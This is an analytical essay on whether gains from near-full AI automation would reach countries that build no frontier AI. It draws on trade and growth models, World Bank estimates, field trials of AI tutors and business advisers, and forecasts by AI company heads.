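# Would Post-Labor Abundance Reach Countries That Do Not Build Frontier AI?

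## What abundance after labor means, and how gains cross borders

Post-labor abundance is a possible future in which machines do most paid work and output per person is many times today's. The idea goes back at least to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which The Argument's column *We may miss the sweatshops* mentions as an early picture of a world without work. More recently, the heads of companies building artificial intelligence have started to forecast it, and economists have begun to model it. Most of this discussion concerns the United States. Nearly all the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are American or Chinese. Most of the world's people live in other countries and depend on what they or their relatives earn by working. If that work loses its value, they will need some other claim on what the machines produce.

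Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave a bold version of the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, calling AI and robotics "the path to abundance for all" and the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living. He reasons that output equals the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, and he expects robots to outnumber people. In the benign case, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, Musk thinks that probably nobody will have a job and that goods and services will not run short. It is less clear who would pay a universal high income, and to whom; the basic-income proposals that Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* describes would have the US federal government pay Americans.

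Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects similar abundance, but with more work left for people. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he forecasts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, that robots will run whole supply chains and build more robots, and that the cost of intelligence will fall toward the cost of electricity. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new things to do. A year later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. TechRadar (2026) took its headline, *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, from the same plan. All of these people sell the technology, so their forecasts are better evidence of what the industry is aiming at than of what will happen.

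### Three futures under one name

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary very widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares estimates from banks, the OECD and academic economists. In the most skeptical, the world of 2035 barely differs from today's. Much of the gap comes from people imagining different things, three of which are worth distinguishing.

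In a future of modest productivity gains, AI is a useful tool and the economy continues much as before. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's own institute, simulate several paths to 2030 using largely American data. On their modest path, AI affects 4 percent of the tasks in the economy and GDP ends up 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI, or about ten extra months of ordinary growth. Many economists expect a similar outcome. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) predicted that US output and productivity would stay close to their historical trends through 2030, even though they also expected AI to improve a great deal. They gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14 percent chance.

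When AI automates cognitive work, it takes over much of what managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers do, while builders and electricians carry on as before. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme path, AI affects about half of cognitive workers' tasks by 2030. GDP is then 32 percent higher than on the path without AI, and unemployment is close to 12 percent. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher because their labor has become scarce relative to everything else. The model does not include rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why its projections stop at 2030. A future like this would threaten Indian software exporters well before Bangladeshi garment factories, but higher wages for American electricians would not necessarily help Bangladeshi garment workers.

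Full automation means that machines can do nearly all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, starts from the slightly weaker premise that every kind of work can be replicated with some finite amount of computing power, or compute. (For physical work, compute includes the energy and machinery.) Replication may be expensive at first, but the stock of compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy or moving goods, is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep expanding without it. While only people do a bottleneck task, it limits the rest of the economy and its price rises, so automating it eventually becomes profitable. From then on, a worker's labor is worth the compute it saves. The wage can be no higher than A × C, where A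 is the output that one unit of compute yields and C is the compute needed to replicate a person's most demanding work.

That is still a positive wage, and Restrepo expects it to be higher on average than wages before such AI existed. It just stops rising with GDP. Labor's share of total income can be no larger than

human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

where human compute is C added up over all workers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain. With the higher figure and eight billion people, human compute comes to roughly 10^28, so machines with a capacity of 10^30 would push labor's share below 1 percent. Today's machines have about 10^21, which leaves a long way to go.

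Other models predict lower pay. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while economic growth settles at 18 percent a year. Theory alone has not settled whether wages will end up higher or lower, which matters enormously to people who own no assets.

Only full or nearly full automation counts as post-labor abundance. Evidence from scenarios with less automation is still relevant, since a country would presumably pass through them first.

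### Who builds frontier AI

In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are some months behind. This report therefore treats the United States and China as AI-building countries and all others, rich or poor, as non-building countries. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) also identifies these two as the early leaders and predicts that value in AI supply chains will keep flowing to them.

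The boundary between building and non-building countries is blurred. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download their trained parameters and run them, so a country can have a nearly first-rate model without having built one. France has Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own large open-weight models, but these trail the frontier, so France narrowly counts as non-building. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but its owner is in California. Some countries also earn a great deal from AI without making any leading model, most obviously Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Citi's *Emerging Markets Economic Outlook & Strategy* (2026) finds that the largest direct beneficiaries so far are the United States and a small group of economies with critical positions in semiconductors and software.

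The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building all-purpose models, but that importing AI tools is not enough.

### Five routes across a border

An early essay by Altman, which the blog ashurstock (2023) reposted, describes two paths to affording a good life: a person gets more money, or prices fall. That is true, but the money comes from several sources, and they behave very differently at a border. What a person can consume is roughly

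(wages + income from assets + share of resource rents + transfers and public services) ÷ prices

This ignores saving and treats taxes as negative transfers. Each term is a separate way gains from AI could reach someone in a country that does not build frontier AI, and a person can gain through one while losing through another.

A country receives wages from abroad when foreigners buy what its workers make, or when its workers move abroad and send money home. Wages can also rise without any exports if cheap AI makes a local farm or clinic more productive. Under full automation, countries would gain less through wages, because an accountant in Manila could not keep charging more than it costs to run an AI accountant.

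People can receive income from assets without working. A German whose pension fund holds shares in American chip and software companies receives part of the AI rents, meaning the income from AI above the cost of supplying it. They would still receive this income if nobody in Germany ever trained a model.

Resource rents are what a mine or an oil field earns beyond the cost of extraction. Data centers and robots need metals and electricity, so these rents may well grow, but how much people benefit depends on their share. Rethink Priorities notes that the Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply and remains among the poorest countries. The Argument's column warns that if machines do the mining, the rents go to whichever government has the legal authority to permit it, and that government has no particular need to share them with anyone.

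Transfers and public services include foreign aid, state pensions and free clinics. A government can pay for them from its own taxes or with money from abroad, but The Argument finds little precedent for large, sustained payments from rich countries to poor ones.

Lower prices are the only route by which gains can cross borders without a deliberate transfer. If AI makes medical advice or imported machinery cheaper, every buyer gains. A related measure for a whole country is its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. Lower wages can offset the gains from lower prices. Suppose a garment worker spends a fifth of her pay on things that AI makes 90 percent cheaper, and the rest on food and rent, which cost the same as before. Her basket now costs 82 percent of the old price, so on the same wage she can buy 22 percent more. But if the same technology also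 cuts her wage by 30 percent, she can buy about 15 percent less than before.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a related result from a formal model with one good that machines make, one in fixed supply (such as land) and one that serves as money. When the automated good gets cheaper, the outcome depends on how people respond. If they buy so much more of it that their real spending on it rises, rents on the scarce good fall. If they already have enough and spend less on it, they use the money they save to bid up the scarce good, which benefits its owners. Once demand for the automated good has leveled off, each person's access to the scarce good depends on their purchasing power and how much of the scarce asset they already own. A low price per unit is therefore not enough for abundance, especially for people who own little.

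### Why GDP can rise while residents gain little

GDP measures what a country produces inside its borders, whoever owns the machines. National income measures what its residents receive, which is GDP plus their income from abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. In most countries the two are close enough that people use them interchangeably, but automation could widen the gap. Suppose a foreign company builds a data center in a poor country, adding $100 million a year to GDP. If a few local technicians earn $1 million, the government collects $9 million in tax, and the remaining $90 million goes to the owners abroad, national income rises by only $10 million.

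In Korinek and colleagues' extreme path, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises by about a third. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is almost exactly 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all the increase goes to owners of capital. In the United States, many of those owners are citizens whom the government can tax. If foreigners owned all the new capital in a country and paid no local tax, its GDP could grow by a third without raising residents' income.

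The exact match between old and new labor income is partly a coincidence. The result depends on how readily new capital appears when its return rises, which Korinek and colleagues say nobody has measured. When they assume capital responds much more slowly, their figures imply that total labor income falls by about a sixth. If capital is available without limit at a constant return, labor income rises by about a sixth. So cheap and plentiful machines are good for wages, at least while machines cannot yet do everything.

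People can also become better off without a matching rise in their country's GDP. Norwegians could grow richer from foreign dividends while Norway's GDP stood still, and free medical advice from a chatbot is worth something to a villager even though it adds almost nothing to GDP.

### Five kinds of non-building country

Most poor countries that became rich did so through the wage route, using what economists call export-led growth. They sold labor-intensive goods or services abroad, then moved on to harder ones. South Korea is the standard example. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) puts its GDP per person at $67 in 1953 and $33,000 in 2020. These figures appear to ignore inflation, so the real increase was well short of the 500-fold they suggest, though still enormous. South Korea sold textiles in the 1960s, went into heavy industry in the 1970s and built up electronics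 in the 1980s. Foreigners bought its goods because its workers cost a fraction of what workers in rich countries cost. The sales paid for the next, more demanding industry, and workers who had learned quality control in one factory used it in another. Capable institutions and American support also helped. Japan went first, as the FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026) recounts, and coastal China came after South Korea and Taiwan. The method works only as long as cheap labor is worth something to customers abroad.

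Countries that build no frontier AI depend on the five routes to very different degrees, so a single answer would be wrong for most of them. Later sections refer to the following types of country.

| Kind of country | Examples | What matters most at present |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and capital-owning | Germany, Norway | Income from assets, high wages, a state that can tax |
| Exporter of services | India, the Philippines | Wages for office work done for foreign clients |
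| Exporter of garments | Bangladesh | Wages for factory work |
| Exporter of minerals | Zambia | Resource rents, mainly from copper |
| Very poor, with few exports | Mali | Transfers and the prices of basic goods |

Real countries are more mixed than this. Germany also relies on exporting cars and machinery, and Norway's foreign wealth began as oil money. The Philippines sends nurses and sailors abroad as well as doing office work for foreign clients. All the examples except Germany and Norway are low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank ranks below high income.

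Automation might also hurt some countries sooner than others. If AI automates only cognitive work, it would affect the accountant in Manila and the programmer in India whom *AI could keep poor countries poor* uses as examples of trade in services. Bangladesh's garment workers would be safer until robots can handle cloth cheaply. Zambia might do well in either case if demand for copper rises, provided that the money stays in the country and reaches more than the people who sign the mining licenses. Mali exports little besides gold and cotton. Few Malians work for foreign customers or own shares, so they have less to lose from automation than Bangladeshis do, but also fewer ways to gain from it.

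## The case that cheap AI will reach every country

The most optimistic view is that most of the world will share in AI's gains without anyone arranging it, because AI is cheap to copy and useful nearly everywhere. Of the five routes by which gains could cross a border, this view relies mostly on lower prices and to a lesser extent on higher wages.

### Why a cheap copy might be worth most in poor countries

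Any number of people can use the same trained AI model, because it is a file that can be copied. Running it takes chips and electricity, but nobody has to repeat the training. According to the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the largest American data-center operators will spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's GDP. Two of those operators, Google and Meta, have released open-weight models that a company in Accra can download and adapt without paying any of that bill. The concentration of AI in a few countries therefore spares everyone else a great deal of expense, but it also leaves them dependent on the owners' willingness to keep publishing models. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

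Poor countries are also short of the expertise that these models supply. Software that reads chest scans saves a radiologist in London some time, but in a district with no radiologist it may provide the only reading a patient gets. Training more specialists takes decades and requires teachers whom the country may also lack. AI can do the hardest part of a job so that someone with less training can do the rest, or let a nurse take over screening from a doctor. The World Bank reports that AI imaging in Bangladesh raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye problems by 40 percent.

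AI should be easier to deliver than electricity was, because so many people already own a phone. Smartphones are much rarer than basic phones in low-income countries, but a farmer with a basic phone can still call a number and ask an AI a question. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries. But some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are still offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026).

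The last part of the argument is that a country that imports AI services gains when their price falls, just as an oil importer gains from cheap oil. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on foreign software, designs and engineering advice, and AI cuts their price by 60 percent. It can now buy the same things for $400 million and spend the other $600 million on medicines or machinery, without exporting more. The share of cost savings that sellers pass on to foreign customers depends on how hard they compete. The country also still needs something to sell abroad, because it has to earn the $400 million in foreign currency.

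### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank makes a more cautious version of this case, because it thinks governments will have to act quickly to get these gains. But it is much more optimistic about jobs than most commentary in rich countries. It estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries. Another 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer group could become more productive, and the World Bank's (2026) announcement of the report puts the figure for high-income countries at 18.7 percent. AI might therefore improve between three and four jobs for each one it might replace in the poorer group, compared with only about 1.3 in the richer group.

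These figures come from scoring jobs in 137 countries by how exposed they are to generative AI. The Bank takes a high score to mean that AI will probably replace the worker, and a medium score to mean that it will probably help. This interpretation is a reasonable first guess, but it is not an observation of what employers do. According to the report's foreword, more than a third of jobs in high-income countries are susceptible to automation. The overview puts the figure at 14.2 percent, though the sum of the two categories, 32.9 percent, is close to the foreword's figure.

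Jobs in poor countries look safe from AI largely because few involve office work. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality. A chatbot cannot take over a vegetable stall, and it may not help the stall much either, since almost four-fifths of jobs in low- and middle-income countries fall into neither of the Bank's categories.

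The Bank's growth estimates also imply that AI could make developing countries richer while slowing their catch-up with advanced economies. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies. Developing countries still grow faster, but their lead shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Ignoring differences in population growth, a typical developing country would need about 25 years to halve the ratio of rich countries' incomes to its own at the growth rates without AI, and about 55 years at the rates with AI.

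Wider use of AI would improve those numbers, and most of the Bank's advice is about how to increase that use. It wants countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions, and only later, if they can afford it, advance the technology by building their own frontier models. It emphasizes adaptation most, because tools built for rich countries often fail elsewhere. In Nigeria, a medical tool recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries, where doctors order more of them. A tool that screens for a diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' images because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in the training images. Fixing such problems requires local data, some computing power and people who know the clinics, but not a frontier laboratory.

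A few organizations in developing countries train models from scratch, including Sarvam AI in India and Lelapa AI, which built InkubaLM for five African languages. The Bank regards this as a later stage for most countries, and many have not reached the earlier ones. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

### Small AI and the field trials

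Much of the adaptation that the Bank recommends uses what it calls small AI, meaning tools that work where electricity, internet connections and devices are scarce. Some of these models have few enough parameters to run offline on a phone, and others do one narrow task, such as recognizing a crop disease. The Bank also includes large models in distant data centers if people can reach them by voice call or text message from a basic phone.

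Some of these tools seem to be good value. Nuru, a phone app that can work offline, was better than agricultural extension officers at diagnosing diseased leaves. In a randomized trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often. Rori, a math tutor in Ghana, works by text message. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, for about $5 each. Even a very poor government could afford that. But a text-message tutor is of limited use to a child who cannot read, and the World Bank reports that 89 percent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text.

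Careful evaluations are still rare. By the Bank's count, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure whether it improved patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care. Schools have somewhat better evidence. For example, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in late 2025 with 1,763 pupils in 48 math classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Researchers chose half the classes at random and asked their teachers to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in two of the four weekly math periods for eight weeks. The teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. The other classes had ordinary lessons from teachers who had received the same one-day training.

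By the end, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, 1,637 pupils took the final test, and there was no link between dropping out and a pupil's group. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports a similar gain in Nigeria, about 0.3 standard deviations after six weeks of a classroom program using generative AI, so the Gemini result is less likely to be a fluke.

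Google and Fab AI equate the Sierra Leone gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is so large for about 15 hours of use partly because pupils in those countries usually learn little in a year. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether the gains last. Pupils who were already good at math benefited most. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil started ahead, so a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. The researchers considered the teachers essential and warned against treating the result as a technological fix. Someone also had to provide a device for every two pupils.

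A trial in Kenya is less encouraging, and it bears more directly on income. Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested whether an AI adviser could help small businesses earn more. They recruited 640 entrepreneurs. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, says their businesses ranged from farms to internet cafés. Half the entrepreneurs could ask a GPT-4-based assistant for advice through WhatsApp, and the rest received standard training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then asked about revenue and profits for roughly two and a half months.

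On average, the assistant had no significant effect. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they used it differently. Struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which cost them money without solving their problems. Stronger owners picked out the suggestions that suited their business.

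GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might well ask more about a shop before recommending a price cut. The assistant cost only a few dollars per person, and David Holtz, one of the researchers, thinks a few changes could make it useful to nearly everyone. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet. Even with better advice, a shop might grow by taking customers from the shop next door, which would benefit its owner but might not benefit the town.

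### Amodei's forecast and his doubts

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a much bolder version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what might happen in the five to ten years after AI becomes more capable than people. He is most confident about health. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in that time, and proposes the goal of making developing countries substantially healthier than rich countries are today. Some inventions would make distribution easier. A malaria vaccine given once is simpler to deliver than treatment for each new infection, and eliminating a disease by targeting the mosquitoes that carry it takes a few central decisions instead of millions of clinic visits.

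Amodei also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year. Half of this would come from better economic decisions, with AI systems doing the work of finance ministers and central bankers. The other half would come from new technologies spreading through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present GDP per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so ten years is about right but five is too short. Population growth would lower both figures.

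The larger difficulty is the source of the first 10 percent. Amodei's precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew at about that rate in the late twentieth century, and he cites export-led growth as one of the policies responsible. But if Ethiopia adopted the same policy on an AI's advice, it could find that foreign customers with robots no longer want its goods. Amodei acknowledges that automation creates problems for countries that have not yet industrialized, but he leaves economists and policymakers to solve them.

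Amodei has other doubts too, which readers leave out when they cite the essay as a prediction of worldwide plenty. He is less sure that AI can reduce inequality and raise growth than that it can invent things, because economies depend on people, who may be corrupt, may distrust a good treatment or may not want an AI system setting policy. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented growth in developing countries, and he does not expect those who are behind to catch up fully in the first few years.

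His later statements are mixed. In India in 2026, he said that the country still had a lot of catch-up growth ahead and that AI could help bring it about, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he predicted that growth would come easily and that distributing wealth would be hard. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that poor countries catch up when foreign capital and know-how reach their underused workers, and asked him what happens once labor is no longer scarce.

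Amodei answered that philanthropy should play some role but growth from within is better. He suggested building data centers in Africa and starting AI-driven drug companies in developing countries, with local people founding the companies and supervising the AI. He said explicitly that this was for the transition, while people still have something to do. If foreigners owned the data centers, most of the income would go abroad. An African government that owned them, or taxed them well, would do much better, but the gain would then come from ownership or taxation, not from the spread of cheap AI.

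### What cheap services cannot pay for

A villager who gets a correct diagnosis from her phone still has to buy the medicine. The Kenyan trial is unusual among these field trials in measuring participants' earnings, and the average effect on them was indistinguishable from zero. Economists often translate better test scores into higher future earnings because people who know more math have tended to earn more. That calculation assumes that employers will still pay people for knowing math when today's pupils in Port Loko are adults. If machines do most of the work by then, education will still be worth having but will do little to help people earn a living.

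The Bank's job figures are similarly limited because they measure exposure to generative AI, which mainly affects office work, and leave out robots. The report notes that AI's effects will depend on whether its capabilities spread to manual tasks. Under full automation, they would by definition spread to those tasks, and the farming, sewing and building jobs that look safest now would no longer be safe. The 4.5 percent figure is therefore useful to a finance minister planning for the next few years, but it gives no reason to expect poor countries to do well in a post-labor world.

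The argument about copying is much stronger. Full automation would make it easier to produce vaccine formulas, lessons and designs for water pumps, and copying them would still cost almost nothing. Even a country that had lost all its export customers could use free models in its clinics and on its farms. But a pump also needs steel, and the robot that installs it needs energy. If robots could build more robots, those costs might fall so far that a little money would buy a great deal. That is probably the best reply an optimist can make, but people would still need some money. Zambia has copper to sell, and its government could use the revenue to buy machines. A landless family in Mali would have nothing to sell, and would depend on its government sharing the country's gold revenue or on help from abroad.

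## The case that poorer countries will fall further behind

Cheap AI may lower the price of the software and medical advice that a poor country imports, but pessimists argue that it may also lower what foreigners will pay for the country's garments, office work or oil. Pessimists mean different things by "falling behind". Some economists think whole countries could become poorer than they are now. Others expect poor countries to get richer, but years after the leaders do, or to keep catching up, but more slowly than they would have without AI.

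### When technology cheapens a country's exports

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could make some countries poorer in absolute terms. Most poor countries' exports depend on their abundant labor or natural resources. If AI lets the rest of the world produce the same goods with less of both, these countries' terms of trade worsen, and a container of shirts buys fewer tractors than before.

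Their model has a poor country that owns nothing but labor. It makes labor-intensive parts and exchanges them for consumer goods. Rich countries combine the parts with capital, which here includes workers' skills. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its raw labor and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The poor country sells only labor, so its wage is also its terms of trade. Automation raises α, because capital takes over tasks that people used to do. World output then rises, which increases the demand for everything, including labor, but labor receives a smaller share of that output. A small rise in α lowers the wage if

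K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

Suppose the world's capital per worker (K/L) is 3 in the model's units, and automation raises capital's share of income (α) from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 12 percent, but labor's share drops from 60 to 50 percent, so wages fall by 7 percent. If K/L is 10, the same change raises output by 26 percent and wages by 5 percent. Automation is therefore better for people without capital when the world has plenty of capital. A country that owns some capital also receives part of the gain. With K/L at 3, a country loses only if its capital per worker is below about a quarter of the world average, which is probably true of Mali but not of Germany.

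These are short-run results. Higher returns should lead people to accumulate more capital, and Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers must eventually gain if capital and labor are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate stays the same. Workers may not gain if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If machines can fully replace workers, competition from machines holds wages down and the long-run gains go to the owners of that resource. Zambia might then have a valuable export in copper, while Bangladesh, which relies on its labor, might not have one.

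Technology that saves natural resources would hurt a different set of countries. An oil exporter that buys its food with oil money would be in serious trouble if AI made transport and industry much more energy-efficient. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz thought demand for energy and natural resources would probably fall on balance, though they expected exporters of rare-earth metals to fare very differently from exporters of oil. After several years of data-center building, it is much less clear that overall demand will fall.

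They also worry that the AI rents may go to a few "superstar" companies in a few countries. A model is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer, so a single company can serve the whole world, and the data it collects from its users helps it stay ahead. Governments in rich countries used to pay for much of the basic research behind new technology, and anyone could use the results, but AI companies may keep their discoveries to themselves. Open-weight models weaken this argument as long as companies keep releasing good ones.

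A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) point out in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* that compensation across borders is voluntary and limited. AI's effects are uncertain, as Korinek and Stiglitz stress, but they do not consider widespread replacement of labor improbable, and they think even a 10 percent chance of large labor-saving progress would justify planning for it.

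### When a trading partner learns to make the same thing

Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, shows how one country's progress can make another poorer even when nobody forces them to trade. He was writing about American fears of competition from China and India.

In his example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. People in both countries spend half their income on each good, and Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the amounts it consumes of the two goods and taking the square root. Without trade, the United States makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so its income is 50, or 0.5 per person. With trade, each country makes 200 units of the good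 it is relatively better at and exchanges half of them, which doubles both countries' incomes.

Then Chinese workers become 16 times as productive at making good 1, which is America's export. Both countries must now give up four units of good 1 to make one unit of good 2, so neither gains from trading. China is twice as rich as before, but American income falls back to 0.5.

For low- and middle-income countries, the roles would be reversed, and a rich country would use machines to make what a poor country sells. The first three rows below show Samuelson's case, and the last two apply his method to progress in the rich country.

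| Situation | Income per person, rich country | Income per person, poor country |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Poor country becomes 16 times as productive at the rich country's export good | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rich country becomes 4 times as productive at its own export good | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Rich country becomes 16 times as productive at the poor country's export good | 2.0 | 0.05 |

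In both of the last two rows, the rich country's income doubles. The poor country's income either doubles or halves, depending on which good the machines make. So AI that designs better drugs and aircraft should help countries that import them, while AI that answers customers' phone calls would hurt the Philippines, which sells that service.

The example is extreme because trade stops completely, but a country can also lose while its trade grows. In Samuelson's version with three goods, China takes over production of a good that both countries used to make. The United States then imports all of it, and American income falls by about 21 percent. Samuelson did not think such losses justified tariffs, which he expected would often do a country more harm than good.

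### Can a country go on producing for itself?

The poor country's income in the table never falls below 0.05, which is what it would earn without trade. Many optimists argue more generally that robots abroad do not make Malawian soil less fertile or Malawian builders less skilled, so people in Malawi can go on growing food and building houses for one another. Korinek and Stiglitz's poor country lacks this protection because it lives entirely from trade. It makes parts that nobody can eat or wear, and when their price falls far enough, its workers may not earn enough to survive. A real country could move some of those workers into producing for the home market.

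This reply is correct, and it rules out the worst outcomes for most countries, but income without trade may be very low. Bangladesh imports nearly all its cotton and much of its fuel, and it needs foreign currency for medicines and spare parts. It would need some of these imports even to produce goods for itself. It also could not return to how it lived before it exported garments, because its population has more than doubled since 1980 without a matching increase in farmland.

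The reply also applies only to countries as a whole. A garment worker in Dhaka who loses her job cannot go back to growing her own food if she has no land. If many others lose their jobs at the same time, the wages she could earn on someone else's farm will fall, while the farm's owner might do well. Average income could stay above the no-trade level while millions of people fell far below their present standard of living.

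Finally, a country can produce for itself only if it keeps its capital and skilled workers. Samuelson's model assumes that no capital moves between countries. If investors can move their money to wherever returns on machines are highest, the country may have less to produce with than before.

### Robots and the flow of investment

Alonso, Berg, Kothari, Papageorgiou and Rehman built a model at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which capital moves between countries. Three of them explain it in the World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020). A rich country and a poor country both produce goods with labor, ordinary capital and robots, the researchers' term for all the new automation technologies. Robots can replace workers, and the researchers model the AI revolution as a rise in the robots' productivity.

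Wages are higher in the rich country, so its firms use more robots to begin with and gain more when robots improve. The more easily robots replace workers, the more the two countries diverge.

The improvement also makes it profitable to invest in more robots, and in the buildings and equipment that go with them. Most of this demand is in the rich country, so savings that might have paid for a factory in Dhaka pay for one in Ohio instead. The poor country's GDP falls for a time. Its national income should fall by less, because local savers who invest abroad earn the higher return there. But few garment workers have savings to invest.

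The outcome can be worse if robots replace unskilled workers while making skilled workers more productive. Poor countries tend to specialize in goods that need a lot of unskilled labor, and the price of those goods then falls. The lower price further discourages investment, and a poor country's GDP may fall in absolute terms.

The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumption about how easily robots replace workers. They support it with their finding that robots are more common where wages are higher. Firms may be buying robots there to save on labor, but rich countries also have more engineers and more reliable electricity, so the pattern is fairly weak evidence. The researchers advise poor countries to raise productivity and educate their workers, so that robots complement them instead of replacing them. This advice is sensible for the next decade or so, but under full automation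 robots could replace the educated workers too.

### Ten years behind an accelerating leader

A country does not need to lose anything for the gap to widen. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, assumes that every country eventually automates as much as the leaders do. Poor countries just do it later. The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, with output

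Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

In the model, machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. Spreading K units of capital over the automated tasks gives K/f for each, and spreading L units of labor over the rest gives L/(1 − f) for each. People can build machines much faster than the workforce grows, so the economy grows faster as f rises. Under the model's assumptions, f rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. In the central scenario, the leading economies reach full automation in 15 years, and their growth settles at the 18 percent a year that Korinek and Suh projected.

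Coefficient Giving lists four reasons why poor countries would automate later. First, their wages are lower. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year, including power and repairs. It would save an employer $15,000 a year in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but lose an employer $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. Second, machines are harder to pay for in poor countries, where interest rates are higher and could rise further as capital moves to the leading economies. Third, machines need reliable electricity, internet connections, capable managers and somewhere to be installed. A carmaker in China can put a new robot into an existing factory, but Zambia has no car factories. Fourth, AI is currently better at office work than at physical work, and office work is a much larger part of the American economy than of Mali's.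 The model leaves out this last reason.

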